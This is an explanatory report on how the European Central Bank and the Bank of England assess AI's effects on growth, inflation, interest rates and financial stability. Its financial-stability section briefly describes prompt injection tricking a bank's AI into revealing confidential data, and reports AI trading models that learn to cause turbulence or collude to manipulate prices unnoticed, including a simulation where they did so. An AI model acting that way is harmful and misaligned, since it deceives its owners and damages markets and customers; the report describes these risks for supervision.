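# The European Central Bank and the Bank of England on AI: productivity, financial stability and planning for rapid progress

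## What are the two central banks responsible for, and why does AI matter to them?

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro, and the Bank of England sets them for the United Kingdom. Both also supervise large banks. Since 2024, officials at both have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could change their economies and the financial firms they supervise. They have compared AI with electricity, warned about its use in cyber attacks and debated whether it will push inflation up or down. How much weight these statements deserve depends on who made them, what kind of document they appeared in, and how fast the speaker expected AI to advance.

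### Mandates and committees

The ECB's primary objective under the EU treaties is to keep prices stable in the euro area. Its Governing Council defines this as inflation of 2% over the medium term. In the ECB's monetary policy strategy statement (2025), the Council restated that it considers too little inflation as undesirable as too much. Provided prices are stable, the ECB also supports the EU's general economic policies, including balanced growth and full employment. Its other large task is supervising banks. On 1 September 2026 it directly supervised 109 "significant" banks, whose assets total about €29.5 trillion according to the ECB's banking supervision website. It supervises smaller banks indirectly (ECB, *List of supervised banks*).

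In Britain the Government sets the inflation target, which is also 2%. The Bank of England uses monetary policy primarily to meet that target and secondarily to support the Government's aims for growth and employment, according to its *Inflation and interest rates FAQs*. The *Bank of England Act 1998*, as amended, also requires the Bank to "protect and enhance" the stability of the UK financial system. The ECB contributes to financial stability too, but this is not the main job of any of its decision-making bodies.

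The Bank pursues its stability objective through the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which dates from 2011. After the Government bailed out banks in the 2008 crisis, policymakers concluded that supervising banks one at a time was not enough, so the FPC looks for risks to the whole system. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, is responsible for the soundness of individual firms. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page, the FPC can give binding directions to the PRA and to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a separate regulator. It can also make recommendations to them, which they must either follow or publicly explain why they have not.

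A six-member Executive Board manages the ECB's daily business. In June 2026 its members were President Christine Lagarde, Vice-President Boris Vujčić, Piero Cipollone, Frank Elderson, Philip Lane and Isabel Schnabel. They and the governors of the 21 national central banks form the Governing Council, which takes monetary policy decisions every six weeks, according to the ECB's *Governing Council* page. When Lane or Schnabel expresses a view on AI, the other 26 members may not share it. A separate Supervisory Board, chaired by Claudia Buch, drafts decisions about banks for the Governing Council to adopt.

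Governor Andrew Bailey heads the Bank of England, with four Deputy Governors: Sarah Breeden for financial stability, Clare Lombardelli for monetary policy, Dave Ramsden for markets and banking and, since 1 July 2026, Katharine Braddick for prudential regulation. The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets Bank Rate, the Bank's main interest rate. According to the Bank's *Monetary Policy Committee* page, its nine members are the Governor, all the deputies except Braddick, the chief economist and four external members. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) has thirteen members: the Governor, all four deputies, another senior Bank official, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), five outside experts and a Treasury official without a vote. Bailey, Breeden, Lombardelli and Ramsden sit on both committees, so they may discuss both AI's effect on growth and the threat it poses to markets.

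Each MPC member has one vote, and the result can be close. In February 2026, five members voted to hold Bank Rate at 3.75% and four voted to cut it to 3.5% (Bank of England, *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026*, 2026).

### How much weight each document carries

A staff blog post carries the least weight. In March 2026 an ECB Blog post compared hiring at European firms that do and do not use AI, and found that heavy users were more likely to be taking on staff. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported the finding but cautioned that it was not necessarily the ECB's view.

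A speech commits only the speaker, not the committee. For the MPC this is deliberate. The Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that oversees the Bank, expects MPC members to be visibly independent and to account for policy through speeches and interviews, as an external member recalled in the Bank of England's *Independence and responsibility*. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, Breeden (2026) declined to anticipate the assessment that the FPC was due to publish a week later. Speeches are still good evidence of what voting members think, and sometimes an early sign of where a committee is heading.

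A committee's published text is its agreed position. The FPC publishes a record of each meeting, usually four a year, and occasional papers on single subjects, including one on AI in April 2025. Twice a year it also publishes a legally required report to Parliament, most recently the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) in July. The ECB publishes accounts of the Governing Council's monetary policy meetings, and the Council publishes a strategy statement roughly every five years.

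In the 2025 version, the Council listed AI, along with geopolitics and demography, among the changes that would keep inflation uncertain. It also committed to the "appropriate use" of scenarios when setting interest rates, but it did not link this commitment to AI or promise to build an AI scenario.

Some supervisory documents oblige banks to act, but many do not. The Bank of England's guide to PRA policy distinguishes binding rules from supervisory statements, which set out what the PRA expects and leave firms some judgement about how to meet it. The PRA publishes discussion papers and consultation papers earlier, while it is still deciding on a policy. One supervisory statement, SS1/23, covers the risk that a bank's models are wrong. In October 2025 the PRA met 21 firms to discuss how the statement's principles apply to AI, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management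 roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). The PRA was applying an existing expectation and made no new rule.

### How AI reaches a central bank's work

AI matters to central banks first because of its effect on the economy. Inflation tends to rise when spending outruns what an economy can produce. AI may raise output per worker, which would let the economy grow faster without pushing up prices, but companies have to spend money on data centres before those gains arrive. Policymakers at Sintra kept returning to this timing problem, according to The Next Web's *AI's hopes and fears take over the world's big central-bank gathering* (2026), which reported that the major AI firms had committed roughly $300bn to investment in 2025, while US output per hour rose by only about 2.2%. If a central bank cuts interest rates in expectation of gains that come late, it will let inflation rise, but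 if it overlooks real gains, it will keep rates too high and people will lose jobs. Lane (2026), in *AI and the euro area economy*, added that AI may also speed up innovation, and so raise the rate of growth as well as the level of output.

The second way AI affects the central banks' work is through the financial system. Lenders may rely on AI models that share a flaw, traders' systems may all sell at once, and criminals may use AI to break into banks' computer systems. The FPC set out these dangers in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). By July 2026 the FPC judged that advances in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, had significantly increased the risk from cyber attacks and operational failures. The two ways are also connected, because if AI ruins the business of a company that has borrowed heavily, its lenders lose money.

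Central banks also use such technology themselves. In its plans for streamlining supervision, the ECB (2025) reported that it is using digital tools to direct its supervisors' time to the largest risks. Breeden has suggested that AI agents could help simulate the whole financial system.

### Slow diffusion, rapid progress and transformative AI

If AI diffuses slowly, it behaves like electricity and other earlier general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use and which change how they produce. Firms take years to reorganise around it, and the gains build up over decades. The FPC had roughly this in mind in 2025 when it wrote of economic changes "over the coming decades". A central bank would have time to see the change in its data and adjust its forecasts.

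Rapid progress means that AI's abilities improve so quickly that large changes come within months or a few years, before firms and regulators have adapted. Breeden described something close to this at Sintra. In 2019 the length of the software tasks that the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months, and by 2024 about every four. The first rate slightly more than triples the length in a year, and the second multiplies it by eight. One possible cause of still faster progress is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each advance helps produce the next. Breeden called this "recursive self-learning". She admitted that the spring's advances had come as a surprise and told central banks to prepare for more.

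Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by doing most of the work that people now do. Because the term refers to the size of the economic effect, rapid progress in AI need not result in transformative AI. Breeden treated AI's capability, the supply of computing power, the spread of AI across the economy and the finance that pays for it all as separate factors. Slow adoption, or a shortage of computing power or finance, could limit AI's effect on the economy even while models kept improving. For example, a model that can do an accountant's job will not affect wage data until firms use it.

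Central bankers use the word "transformative" more loosely. The FPC judged at the start of its 2025 paper that AI is "likely to have a transformative impact", and Lane called AI "potentially-transformative" while comparing it with electricity and the internet. These phrases don't show that the FPC or Lane had considered an economy in which AI does most of the work.

By late 2026, outside forecasters took the faster possibilities much more seriously. One was the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones, even if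 it could have the best people in the world instead. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. This would count as transformative AI if firms then put it to use.

Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on evidence from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR had estimated that the AI developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%.

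This is a lot to infer from an estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters wrote quickly and warned of possible errors in their modelling, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Their record is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. As recently as August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gathered several other forecasters' reactions to METR's estimate and found both alarm and many remaining sceptics.

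No committee would set interest rates based on a forecast that can move this far in three months. But central banks could still use it for planning, because they routinely test the financial system against events they think are unlikely.

### A scale for judging planning

In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Breeden replied in a letter that the Bank was already running scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The disagreement is hard to settle because "scenario analysis" can mean anything from a paragraph of speculation to a test that occupies banks for months. A five-step scale makes the claims easier to compare. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

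| Step | What the central bank has done | Example: AI replaces many office workers within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mentioned | Named the possibility | An official lists sudden job losses among the risks |
| 2. Described as a scenario | Worked out a chain of events | A committee explains how lost salaries lead to missed mortgage payments and then to losses at banks |
| 3. Given numbers | Attached sizes, dates or probabilities | Staff estimate unemployment, house prices and loan losses for each year |
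| 4. Used in an exercise | Had firms or its own staff work through the scenario | Banks calculate their losses and report how they would respond |
| 5. Allowed to change policy | Let the results bear on an interest rate, a capital requirement or a rule | The FPC decides whether banks need more capital |

Both institutions reach the fourth step with other risks. In 2026 the ECB ran a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk, in which banks start from a bad outcome and work out what could cause it. The Bank of England has run a system-wide exploratory scenario, which tests how banks, insurers, funds and markets react to one another in a shock. The Bank is now exploring changes to the market in which investors borrow against UK government bonds, so that exercise is moving towards the fifth step.

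A central bank can be at different steps for different possibilities. Simulating AI trading programs that all sell together would count as the fourth step for that danger, but would not advance the bank's planning for transformative AI. The source also matters, because a Deputy Governor's speech and an FPC report may both stop at the first step, but only the report gives the committee's position.

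## What do they expect AI to do to growth, jobs, inflation and interest rates?

The ECB's latest estimate of AI's effect on growth is modest. On 4 December 2026, Vice-President Boris Vujčić told a conference in Paris that fast, widespread adoption of AI could raise the euro area's annual productivity growth by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points for the next ten years. Slower adoption would add about half as much (Stanciuc, 2026, *ECB’s Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity growth*). After ten years of fast adoption, output would be 3–4% larger than without AI. This would help an economy with weak productivity growth and a shrinking working-age population, but it would fall far short of an industrial revolution. Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey expects AI to have a large effect eventually, and compares it with electricity, which took decades to raise growth.

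### How economists arrive at modest numbers

Vujčić was presenting ECB staff estimates, and Lane had given similar ones in March. The method behind them resembles one in the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu treated the economy as a list of tasks, estimated the share that AI would affect within ten years, and multiplied that share by the average cost saving on those tasks. The result approximates the rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output for given amounts of labour and capital.

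Acemoglu began with an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. He assumed that firms would find AI profitable for only 23% of these within ten years, which left 4.6% of all tasks. He expected AI to save about 27% of labour costs on those tasks, or about 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, the ten-year total that Lane cited. That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

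The calculation is now mainly of historical interest, because its inputs are based on the AI of 2023. Acemoglu took his estimates of cost savings from early experiments with chatbots. In one, ChatGPT cut the time people needed for professional writing tasks by 40%. In another, an AI assistant helped customer support agents resolve about 15% more issues per hour.

ECB staff chose more generous inputs. They assumed that AI could affect 40–60% of GDP and would raise productivity by 40% on the tasks concerned. They then varied the speed of adoption. On the slow path, modelled on earlier general-purpose technologies, 40% of employees use AI after ten years, and TFP grows by about 0.2 points a year more than it otherwise would. The fast path follows the actual spread of AI after ChatGPT's release, with 40% of employees using it after three years and smaller increases after that. The fast path produces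 the 0.3 to 0.4 points. Multiplying the slow path's inputs would give at least 0.6 points a year, so the staff must have applied a further discount, which Lane did not explain.

Lane also listed outside estimates from the economists Antonin Bergaud, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and from the OECD, Goldman Sachs and McKinsey. The highest is about fifty times the lowest, although they do not all measure the same thing.

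| Estimate | Percentage points added to annual growth | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | under 0.07 | TFP over ten years |
| ECB staff, slow adoption | about 0.2 | Euro area TFP |
| Bergaud | 0.29 | Euro area productivity |
| ECB staff, fast adoption | 0.3–0.4 | Euro area TFP |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 (median) | TFP |
| OECD | 0.4–1.3 | Output per worker or hour in countries such as the US and UK |
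| Goldman Sachs (2023) | about 1.5 | The same, if adoption is widespread |
| McKinsey (2023) | up to 3.4 | Productivity to 2040, including other automation |

Rapid progress in AI would change every input to Acemoglu's formula. If AI cut costs by 40% on half of all tasks, the formula would give a gain of 20%, or about 1.8 points a year over ten years and more than 6 points a year over three. But the formula is reliable only for small changes, and it leaves out new products and faster research.

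Lane acknowledged studies that do allow for AI speeding up innovation. In the most optimistic, AI does the mental work, robots do the physical work, and computing power generates most of the economy's value. He contrasted these with the "weakest link" argument, that tasks which are hard to automate will hold back everything that depends on them. For example, even if AI could design a drug in a day, patients would still have to wait for the trials. Lane expected this debate to last a long time and devoted the rest of his speech to the shorter run.

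### How far AI has spread in the euro area

The share of workers using AI is already above the slow path. In the ECB's Consumer Expectations Survey, which polls roughly 20,000 people a month in 11 countries, the share using AI at work rose from 26% of workers in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Three ECB economists published these figures on the ECB Blog in August, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). The internet and personal computers took about a decade to reach the level of use AI had reached by 2025.

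The median user reported saving three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time. Since only 48.8% of workers both use AI and save time with it, the saving across the economy is about 3.8% of hours. If workers had turned all of that time into extra output, it would have added roughly one percentage point a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, about three times the staff estimate for fast adoption. But people may overstate how much time they save, and they may not spend it on more work. People who use AI to write or fix code save almost eight hours a week, but only about 8% of workers do this.

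About 70% of euro area firms surveyed in 2025 used AI to some extent, but only 7% described their use as significant. These figures come from *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, in which Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues analysed answers from around 6,000 firms in 12 countries to the June and December rounds of the ECB's Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises (SAFE). On average, firms that used AI were no more productive than those that did not. The exception was information technology and research, where even light users were more likely to report rising productivity.

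Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia (2026), in *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don't?*, examined what keeps firms from using AI intensively. Firms most often cited a shortage of AI skills (40%), followed by the limited usefulness of current AI for their business (28%) and incompatibility with existing systems (26%). More than 84% of intensive users had invested in AI, against 33% of moderate users. Many firms also don't know how much their rivals are doing. In an experiment described by Ferrando and colleagues, firms raised their planned AI investment rates by nearly 2 percentage points after surveyors told them how many of their competitors had invested in AI.

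The euro area is also investing less than the United States. According to Lane, digital investment made up about 13% of total investment in the euro area in 2025 and 27% in the US. He worried that slow adoption would widen the productivity gap between them. Vujčić said Europe hosts less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing capacity, and the US about 75%. Lagarde has also warned about depending on foreign AI. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off two of its most advanced models in Europe and elsewhere because of a US export-control order, and users did not get them back until July. If access can disappear like this, European firms have a reason to hesitate before rebuilding their operations around foreign AI.

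### Jobs

The ECB's evidence on jobs is mildly reassuring so far. Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in a blog post titled *Artificial Intelligence*, studied about 5,300 firms in the SAFE survey, controlling for size, age, sector, country, profitability and business outlook. Overall, firms that used AI were as likely to be adding staff as firms that did not. Significant users were about 4% more likely to be adding staff, and firms that invested in AI were nearly 2% more likely, with small firms driving the effect. Among firms using AI, 15% gave lower labour costs as a reason for using it, and these firms hired less and laid off more.

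This is a correlation at a single point in time. A company that is about to expand may hire people and buy AI, and the available controls may not capture all of its plans. Lebastard and Sondermann limited their conclusions to the next year, and noted that many German companies in a separate survey expected AI to cause some job cuts over five years.

However, Lane reported that managers at very large companies, in their regular conversations with the ECB, named reorganisation around AI as one of the main reasons for their weak hiring plans. *AI and the US labour market* (Pommer, 2026) finds that the number of US jobs in occupations where AI could most easily replace people has fallen in recent years. It is an ECB bulletin article that EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, appears to have republished. In March, Lane saw little evidence of a substantial effect on euro area employment.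 He also warned that AI could intensify job losses in a recession, since it gives firms a substitute for the workers they let go. A survey taken while firms are growing would not reveal this risk.

### Why AI could push inflation up or down

Lane (2026) set out the monetary argument in *AI and monetary policy*, a speech that a colleague delivered for him in Rome on 6 July. The argument starts from a permanent rise in productivity, which lets the economy produce more and eventually raises people's incomes. The effect on inflation depends on whether spending or output rises first.

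Households that expect AI to make them much better off in ten years may save less or borrow more today, and firms may build new capacity in advance. Spending would then rise before AI has made the economy more productive. Demand would exceed supply, prices would rise, and the central bank might have to raise interest rates even though AI would later make goods cheaper to produce.

If people instead learn about the gains only as they arrive, spending grows roughly in step with output and early inflation is much lower. If spending lags behind output, AI pushes inflation down. Lane considered gradual learning more plausible because people are slow to change their spending habits and no one knows whether AI will raise their pay or eliminate their job.

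If AI's gains go mostly to the owners of capital, who tend to save more of their income than workers do, demand will rise by less. Building data centres adds to demand immediately, as does the electricity they use, which may raise energy prices until supply catches up. ECB economists examined an extreme case in which gas met all the electricity demand of AI data centres. European gas prices could then rise by about 9% by 2026, with about 2 percentage points of the rise due to the data centres. Europe would feel some of the pressure on prices even if most AI investment took place in the US and Asia, because it buys the same fuels and components.

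Schnabel (2026) was more definite in *Navigating inflation and employment in an era of supply shocks and AI*, judging AI more likely to raise inflation than to lower it in the short run, because data centres need large investments and AI may create shortages of specialised chips and skilled workers. The company surveys partly support this view. Significant users of AI expected to raise their prices by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users over the next year, and Ferrando and colleagues found no sign that AI was leading firms to expect lower prices.

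Schnabel also argued for more caution now than Alan Greenspan showed as head of the US Federal Reserve in the 1990s, a precedent people often cite in favour of low interest rates. Greenspan correctly recognised that computers were raising the economy's potential before headline statistics showed it. But Schnabel pointed out that productivity data were already showing signs of acceleration by the mid-1990s, while euro area productivity growth was still subdued in March 2026. She added that the public's inflation expectations are more fragile after the surge of recent years. If the ECB kept policy loose because of optimism about AI and inflation returned, she warned, the loss of credibility would be severe.

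### What faster growth would do to the neutral interest rate

AI may also change the neutral interest rate, the real rate at which monetary policy neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Economists often write it as r*. Lane and Schnabel described the link in words, and a standard textbook relation expresses the core of it:

r* = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ (rho) measures impatience, the extra return people want for postponing spending by a year. The expected annual growth of consumption per person is g. The last term, σ (sigma), measures how willing people are to move spending between years when interest rates change. People who expect to be richer later want to spend some of that money now. They can't all do so because the goods don't exist yet, and the interest rate has to rise until they are content to wait. The less willing they are to shift their spending (a low σ), the more the rate has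 to rise.

The table assumes ρ is 1%. The middle row adds 0.35 percentage points to growth, in line with the ECB's fast-adoption estimates. The last row shows a very fast case, in which the economy doubles in about seven years.

| Annual growth per person | r* if σ = 0.5 | r* if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2% |
| 1.35% | 3.7% | 2.35% |
| 10% | 21% | 11% |

The simple relation leaves out ageing and uncertainty, which hold down the neutral rate (r*), so the changes it gives are more informative than the levels. ECB staff put the neutral rate at between 1.75% and 2.5% including inflation, or roughly –0.25% to 0.5% in real terms. With modest growth, AI raises r* by 0.35 to 0.7 percentage points. The ECB would struggle to detect that rise because it is no larger than the width of the staff's range. With very fast growth, r* rises by 9 to 18 percentage points, and interest rates that seem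 high today would be extremely loose.

Such a jump requires people to be confident they will share in the growth. If many fear for their jobs, they will save more, which lowers the neutral rate. Lane also described a path where rates are high at first as investment surges, then fall sharply because capital has become abundant and most income goes to owners who save much of it. In Europe, the neutral rate could fall from the start if investors moved their money to the US and China while European firms licensed AI from abroad.

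How long any increase lasts depends on how AI affects innovation. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve (slow, then fast, then level), productivity ends up permanently higher, but its growth returns to the old rate and r* eventually falls back to its old level. If AI permanently speeds up innovation, productivity growth and r* both stay higher.

A rising neutral rate loosens policy even when the central bank leaves interest rates unchanged. Schnabel concluded that the ECB could accommodate AI simply by not raising rates, without having to cut them. Both she and Lane wanted incoming data to guide policy. In March, staff estimates of the neutral rate had barely moved since 2024. Lane's July speech repeated his March analysis of AI and monetary policy almost word for word, despite the spring's advances in AI.

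Waiting for data is sensible if change is slow enough to measure, but Lagarde has been less confident that it will be. In March 2026 she described a shift from risks that economists could model to "genuine uncertainty" and included fast-moving AI among the causes, according to The Brussels Times' *ECB chief warns shifting economy defies forecasts amid AI and trade turmoil*.

### Electricity's long delay, and whether AI will repeat it

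Britain needs a new source of growth at least as much. From 1990 to 2006, UK potential output grew by about 2.8% a year, of which productivity contributed 2.4 percentage points. In the fifteen years or so after the financial crisis, it grew by 1.3% a year, and productivity contributed only 0.4 points. In *Can AI make Cutlery*, a speech in Sheffield in May 2026, Bailey suggested that growth may have slowed because the internet's contribution has faded and the next general-purpose technology has not yet arrived. He thought the next one was most likely to be AI, combined with robotics.

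Bailey counted eight decades between James Watt's first steam engine and steam's main contribution to growth, and four between Thomas Edison's first New York power station in 1882 and a meaningful rise in productivity growth. Firms need further inventions to make good use of a new technology, and productivity may even slow while they experiment. Bailey accepted that AI has shortened the cycle of invention, perhaps drastically, since developers now replace a model after three or four months. He still expected a somewhat longer wait before AI contributes substantially to growth.

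He found that history offers no single lesson on jobs. AI can displace workers, create new tasks for them, or make firms productive enough to expand and hire. It can also shift income from wages to profits while raising pay for a few specialists. Real wages stagnated until the 1840s in the first industrial revolution, but the electrification of factories later raised wages and the demand for skilled labour. He had said in December 2025 that AI was likely to displace workers but unlikely to cause mass unemployment, according to eWeek's *Bank of England Governor Reckons AI Unlikely to Cause ‘Mass Unemployment’* (2025).

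Bailey and the ECB officials agree that AI is a general-purpose technology, or is likely to become one, and that firms must reorganise before they benefit from it. But the ECB's staff estimates are based on savings on tasks people already do, while Bailey expects the really meaningful gains to come from new products and activities. If he is right, the benefits could be larger and come later than the ECB's figures suggest. Lane also thinks AI would matter most if it sped up innovation, but the staff estimates do not include this. Bailey did not estimate AI's effect on growth or discuss interest rates. His one firm recommendation was to invest in education and AI skills.

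The case for a slow pay-off is strongest for the years up to 2025. The euro area surveys found that most firms were trying AI, few were rebuilding their operations around it, and productivity differed little between users and non-users. This fits the history of electricity, which took decades to benefit factories because people had to redesign them. The case is weaker for the years ahead because the company surveys date from 2025 and do not cover the much more capable models of 2026. Unlike electric motors, AI systems that can carry out long projects may also be able to do some of the redesign themselves.

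## How could AI destabilise the financial system?

AI could disrupt finance well before it shows up in productivity figures. Some lenders already use it to help decide who gets a loan, and criminals can use it to attack a bank that has adopted no AI itself. In *Financial Stability in Focus*, published on 9 April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) raised four concerns: AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, dependence on a few technology providers, and cyber attacks. It presented most of these as risks that might arise if firms used AI more widely and gave it more freedom.

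### The same mistake at every bank

A bank that relies on a faulty AI model to judge borrowers will misprice its loans and lose money. The Prudential Regulation Authority's expectations on model risk already cover this at individual firms, and a named senior manager has to answer for failures. The Financial Policy Committee worried that many banks might build their models from the same open-source components or data, and so all make the same error.

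In an invented example, ten banks each lend £100bn and hold £10bn of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. One bank's model predicts that the bank will lose 1% of its loans, and it charges enough interest to cover that. It actually loses 3%, so the unexpected £2bn comes out of its capital. If it has to keep the same ratio of capital to loans, the remaining £8bn supports only £80bn of lending. The other nine banks can take on the good customers it turns away, so total lending falls by at most £20bn, or 2%.

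If all ten banks used the model, lending would fall from £1,000bn to £800bn, and no healthy bank would be left to step in. Companies that had done nothing wrong would lose credit, and some would fail, causing further losses. Yet each bank's initial loss would be the same £2bn in both cases, so a supervisor who examined the banks one at a time could miss the danger.

The FPC compared this with the 2008 crisis, when lenders collectively mispriced risk. It also said that a biased model could wrongly deny people loans or insurance, leaving firms facing legal claims and disputes over who was liable. In 2025 banks were only beginning to use AI to manage credit risk, mostly with older techniques, though insurers already used it widely to set prices. About half the firms in a 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used.

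### Trading models and Jonathan Hall's argument

In markets, the equivalent danger is herding. Suppose many funds use similar models and borrow to buy the same bonds. When prices fall, their lenders demand more collateral and the funds have to sell bonds. Their sales push prices down further, which forces other funds to sell. Each fund may be acting prudently, but none considers the combined effect of the sales on the market.

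Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, discussed the subject in a 2024 speech at the University of Exeter Business School. The Bank of England later summarised him as arguing that a market full of autonomous AI traders might absorb information better than one shaped by people, but might also cope worse with shocks. The FPC drew on this argument in its 2025 report.

The committee also considered models that cause trouble because it is profitable. A model might learn that it makes more money in turbulent markets and start trading in ways that cause turbulence. Several models might learn to collude without their owners intending or noticing it. A Wharton School simulation gives some support to the concern about collusion. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), AI programs that traded with one another ended up manipulating prices without communicating,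 by repeatedly responding to each other's moves.

AI could also make the financial system more stable. Better models could help funds avoid the overstretched positions that force them to sell. Investment managers could use AI to tailor portfolios to each client, which would make investors less alike. The FPC did not say whether the stabilising or destabilising effects would be stronger. The outcome depends largely on whether firms use a few common models or many different ones.

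The FPC reported that hedge funds and firms that trade with their own money had told Bank staff they were using decision trees and neural networks to predict prices, usually with a person involved in the decision. They said no technique was reliably better than the rest. Some were experimenting with strategies that could run with little human involvement. These are much harder to build, because the model has to choose when to trade and how much, react to other traders, and stay within the law and the firm's appetite for risk. Training such a model takes large amounts of good data, which many markets don't have. A neural network may then behave unpredictably in conditions that weren't in its training data, and its managers may not understand why it holds a position.

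Lack of data is mainly an obstacle for models that learn to trade from scratch. By July 2026 the FPC was emphasising a different problem, that firms could not reliably predict or limit what more autonomous systems would do. The committee expected firms to rely on AI more directly if it began to beat traditional models in tests. Hall returned to the subject that November, warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). At Sintra in June, Breeden had made a similar point about agents reacting in unison. The Bank is now studying such behaviour in a simulated market.

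### Shared suppliers and cyber attacks

Few banks can afford to build the largest AI models, so they rent them from outside companies. Even those that build their own often run them on rented computers. If most banks used the same model to deal with customers and it went down, many could at once be unable to make urgent payments, and moving to another supplier might take too long. Such disruption can happen quickly, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted banking and payment services along with much else.

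The FPC recommended in 2021 that policymakers do more about concentrated suppliers, and in 2023 Parliament addressed part of this problem by creating a regime for "critical third parties". The Bank, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published the regime's rules in November 2024. The Treasury decides which companies the regime covers, and the regulators can then hold those companies directly to resilience standards, instead of relying on each bank to police its own suppliers. The FPC thought that providers of AI models and data might eventually qualify. In July 2026 the FPC was still stressing the importance of putting the regime into operation.

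The FPC expected AI to help both cyber attackers and the banks defending against them. Criminals could write more convincing frauds, produce fake voices and videos, or corrupt the data on which a bank trains its models. They could also use "prompt injection", which means entering instructions that trick a bank's AI into revealing confidential information. Banks could use AI to spot malicious software and money laundering. The committee therefore called the overall effect uncertain. An attack would be most dangerous to the financial system if many banks used AI models with the same weakness, or if people lost confidence in banks that had not been attacked.

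### What the FPC chose to monitor and what it set aside

In 2025 the FPC chose to monitor AI. It planned to rely on a regular survey of firms by the Bank and the FCA, a new consortium of public bodies and companies, conversations with traders, and supervisors' knowledge of individual firms. It might later add reports of AI incidents, system-wide exercises and tests of AI-enabled attacks. AI is hard to monitor by the usual means because a bank can rebuild its internal processes around it without any change in market prices or the bank's published accounts.

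It did name two conditions for going further. If AI made trading much more correlated, the FPC might adjust its existing work on borrowing by hedge funds and other non-banks. If firms came to depend more on the same models or providers, different forms of oversight might be needed. It set no threshold for either condition, so it is hard to say in advance what evidence would be enough.

The FPC set aside AI's effects on business models and market structure. AI might ruin companies that had borrowed from banks, or help hedge funds and other non-banks take a larger share of some markets. The FPC accepted that such effects could be significant, especially in the longer term, but found them too uncertain to assess fully. This was a large omission, because very fast progress in AI would probably harm lenders most through these effects.

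### Frontier models move cyber risk to the front

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, later judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

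The FPC had already concluded in the first quarter that risks in all four of its areas were likely to grow. In an April letter, the Bank and the PRA told the Government that AI would be a supervisory priority for the year, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*. The letter answered a January request, so it was not a reaction to Mythos.

The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury responded more directly in May, with a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They told boards to understand the threat well enough to direct spending, including on old systems that suppliers no longer support. They said firms should be able to find and fix more flaws more quickly, keep track of outside software (including open-source code), restrict access to their networks, and recover quickly from an attack. Firms should also consider automated defences that work as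 fast as AI-driven attacks. Existing resilience rules already cover all of this, but the authorities were asking firms to meet their obligations much faster.

The July *Financial Stability Report* gave the FPC's evidence for the urgency. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, had found that the latest models were the first that could complete simulated attacks on small, undefended company networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve a difficult problem that took a human expert about 12 hours. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had disclosed 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in a month, about twenty times the normal number.

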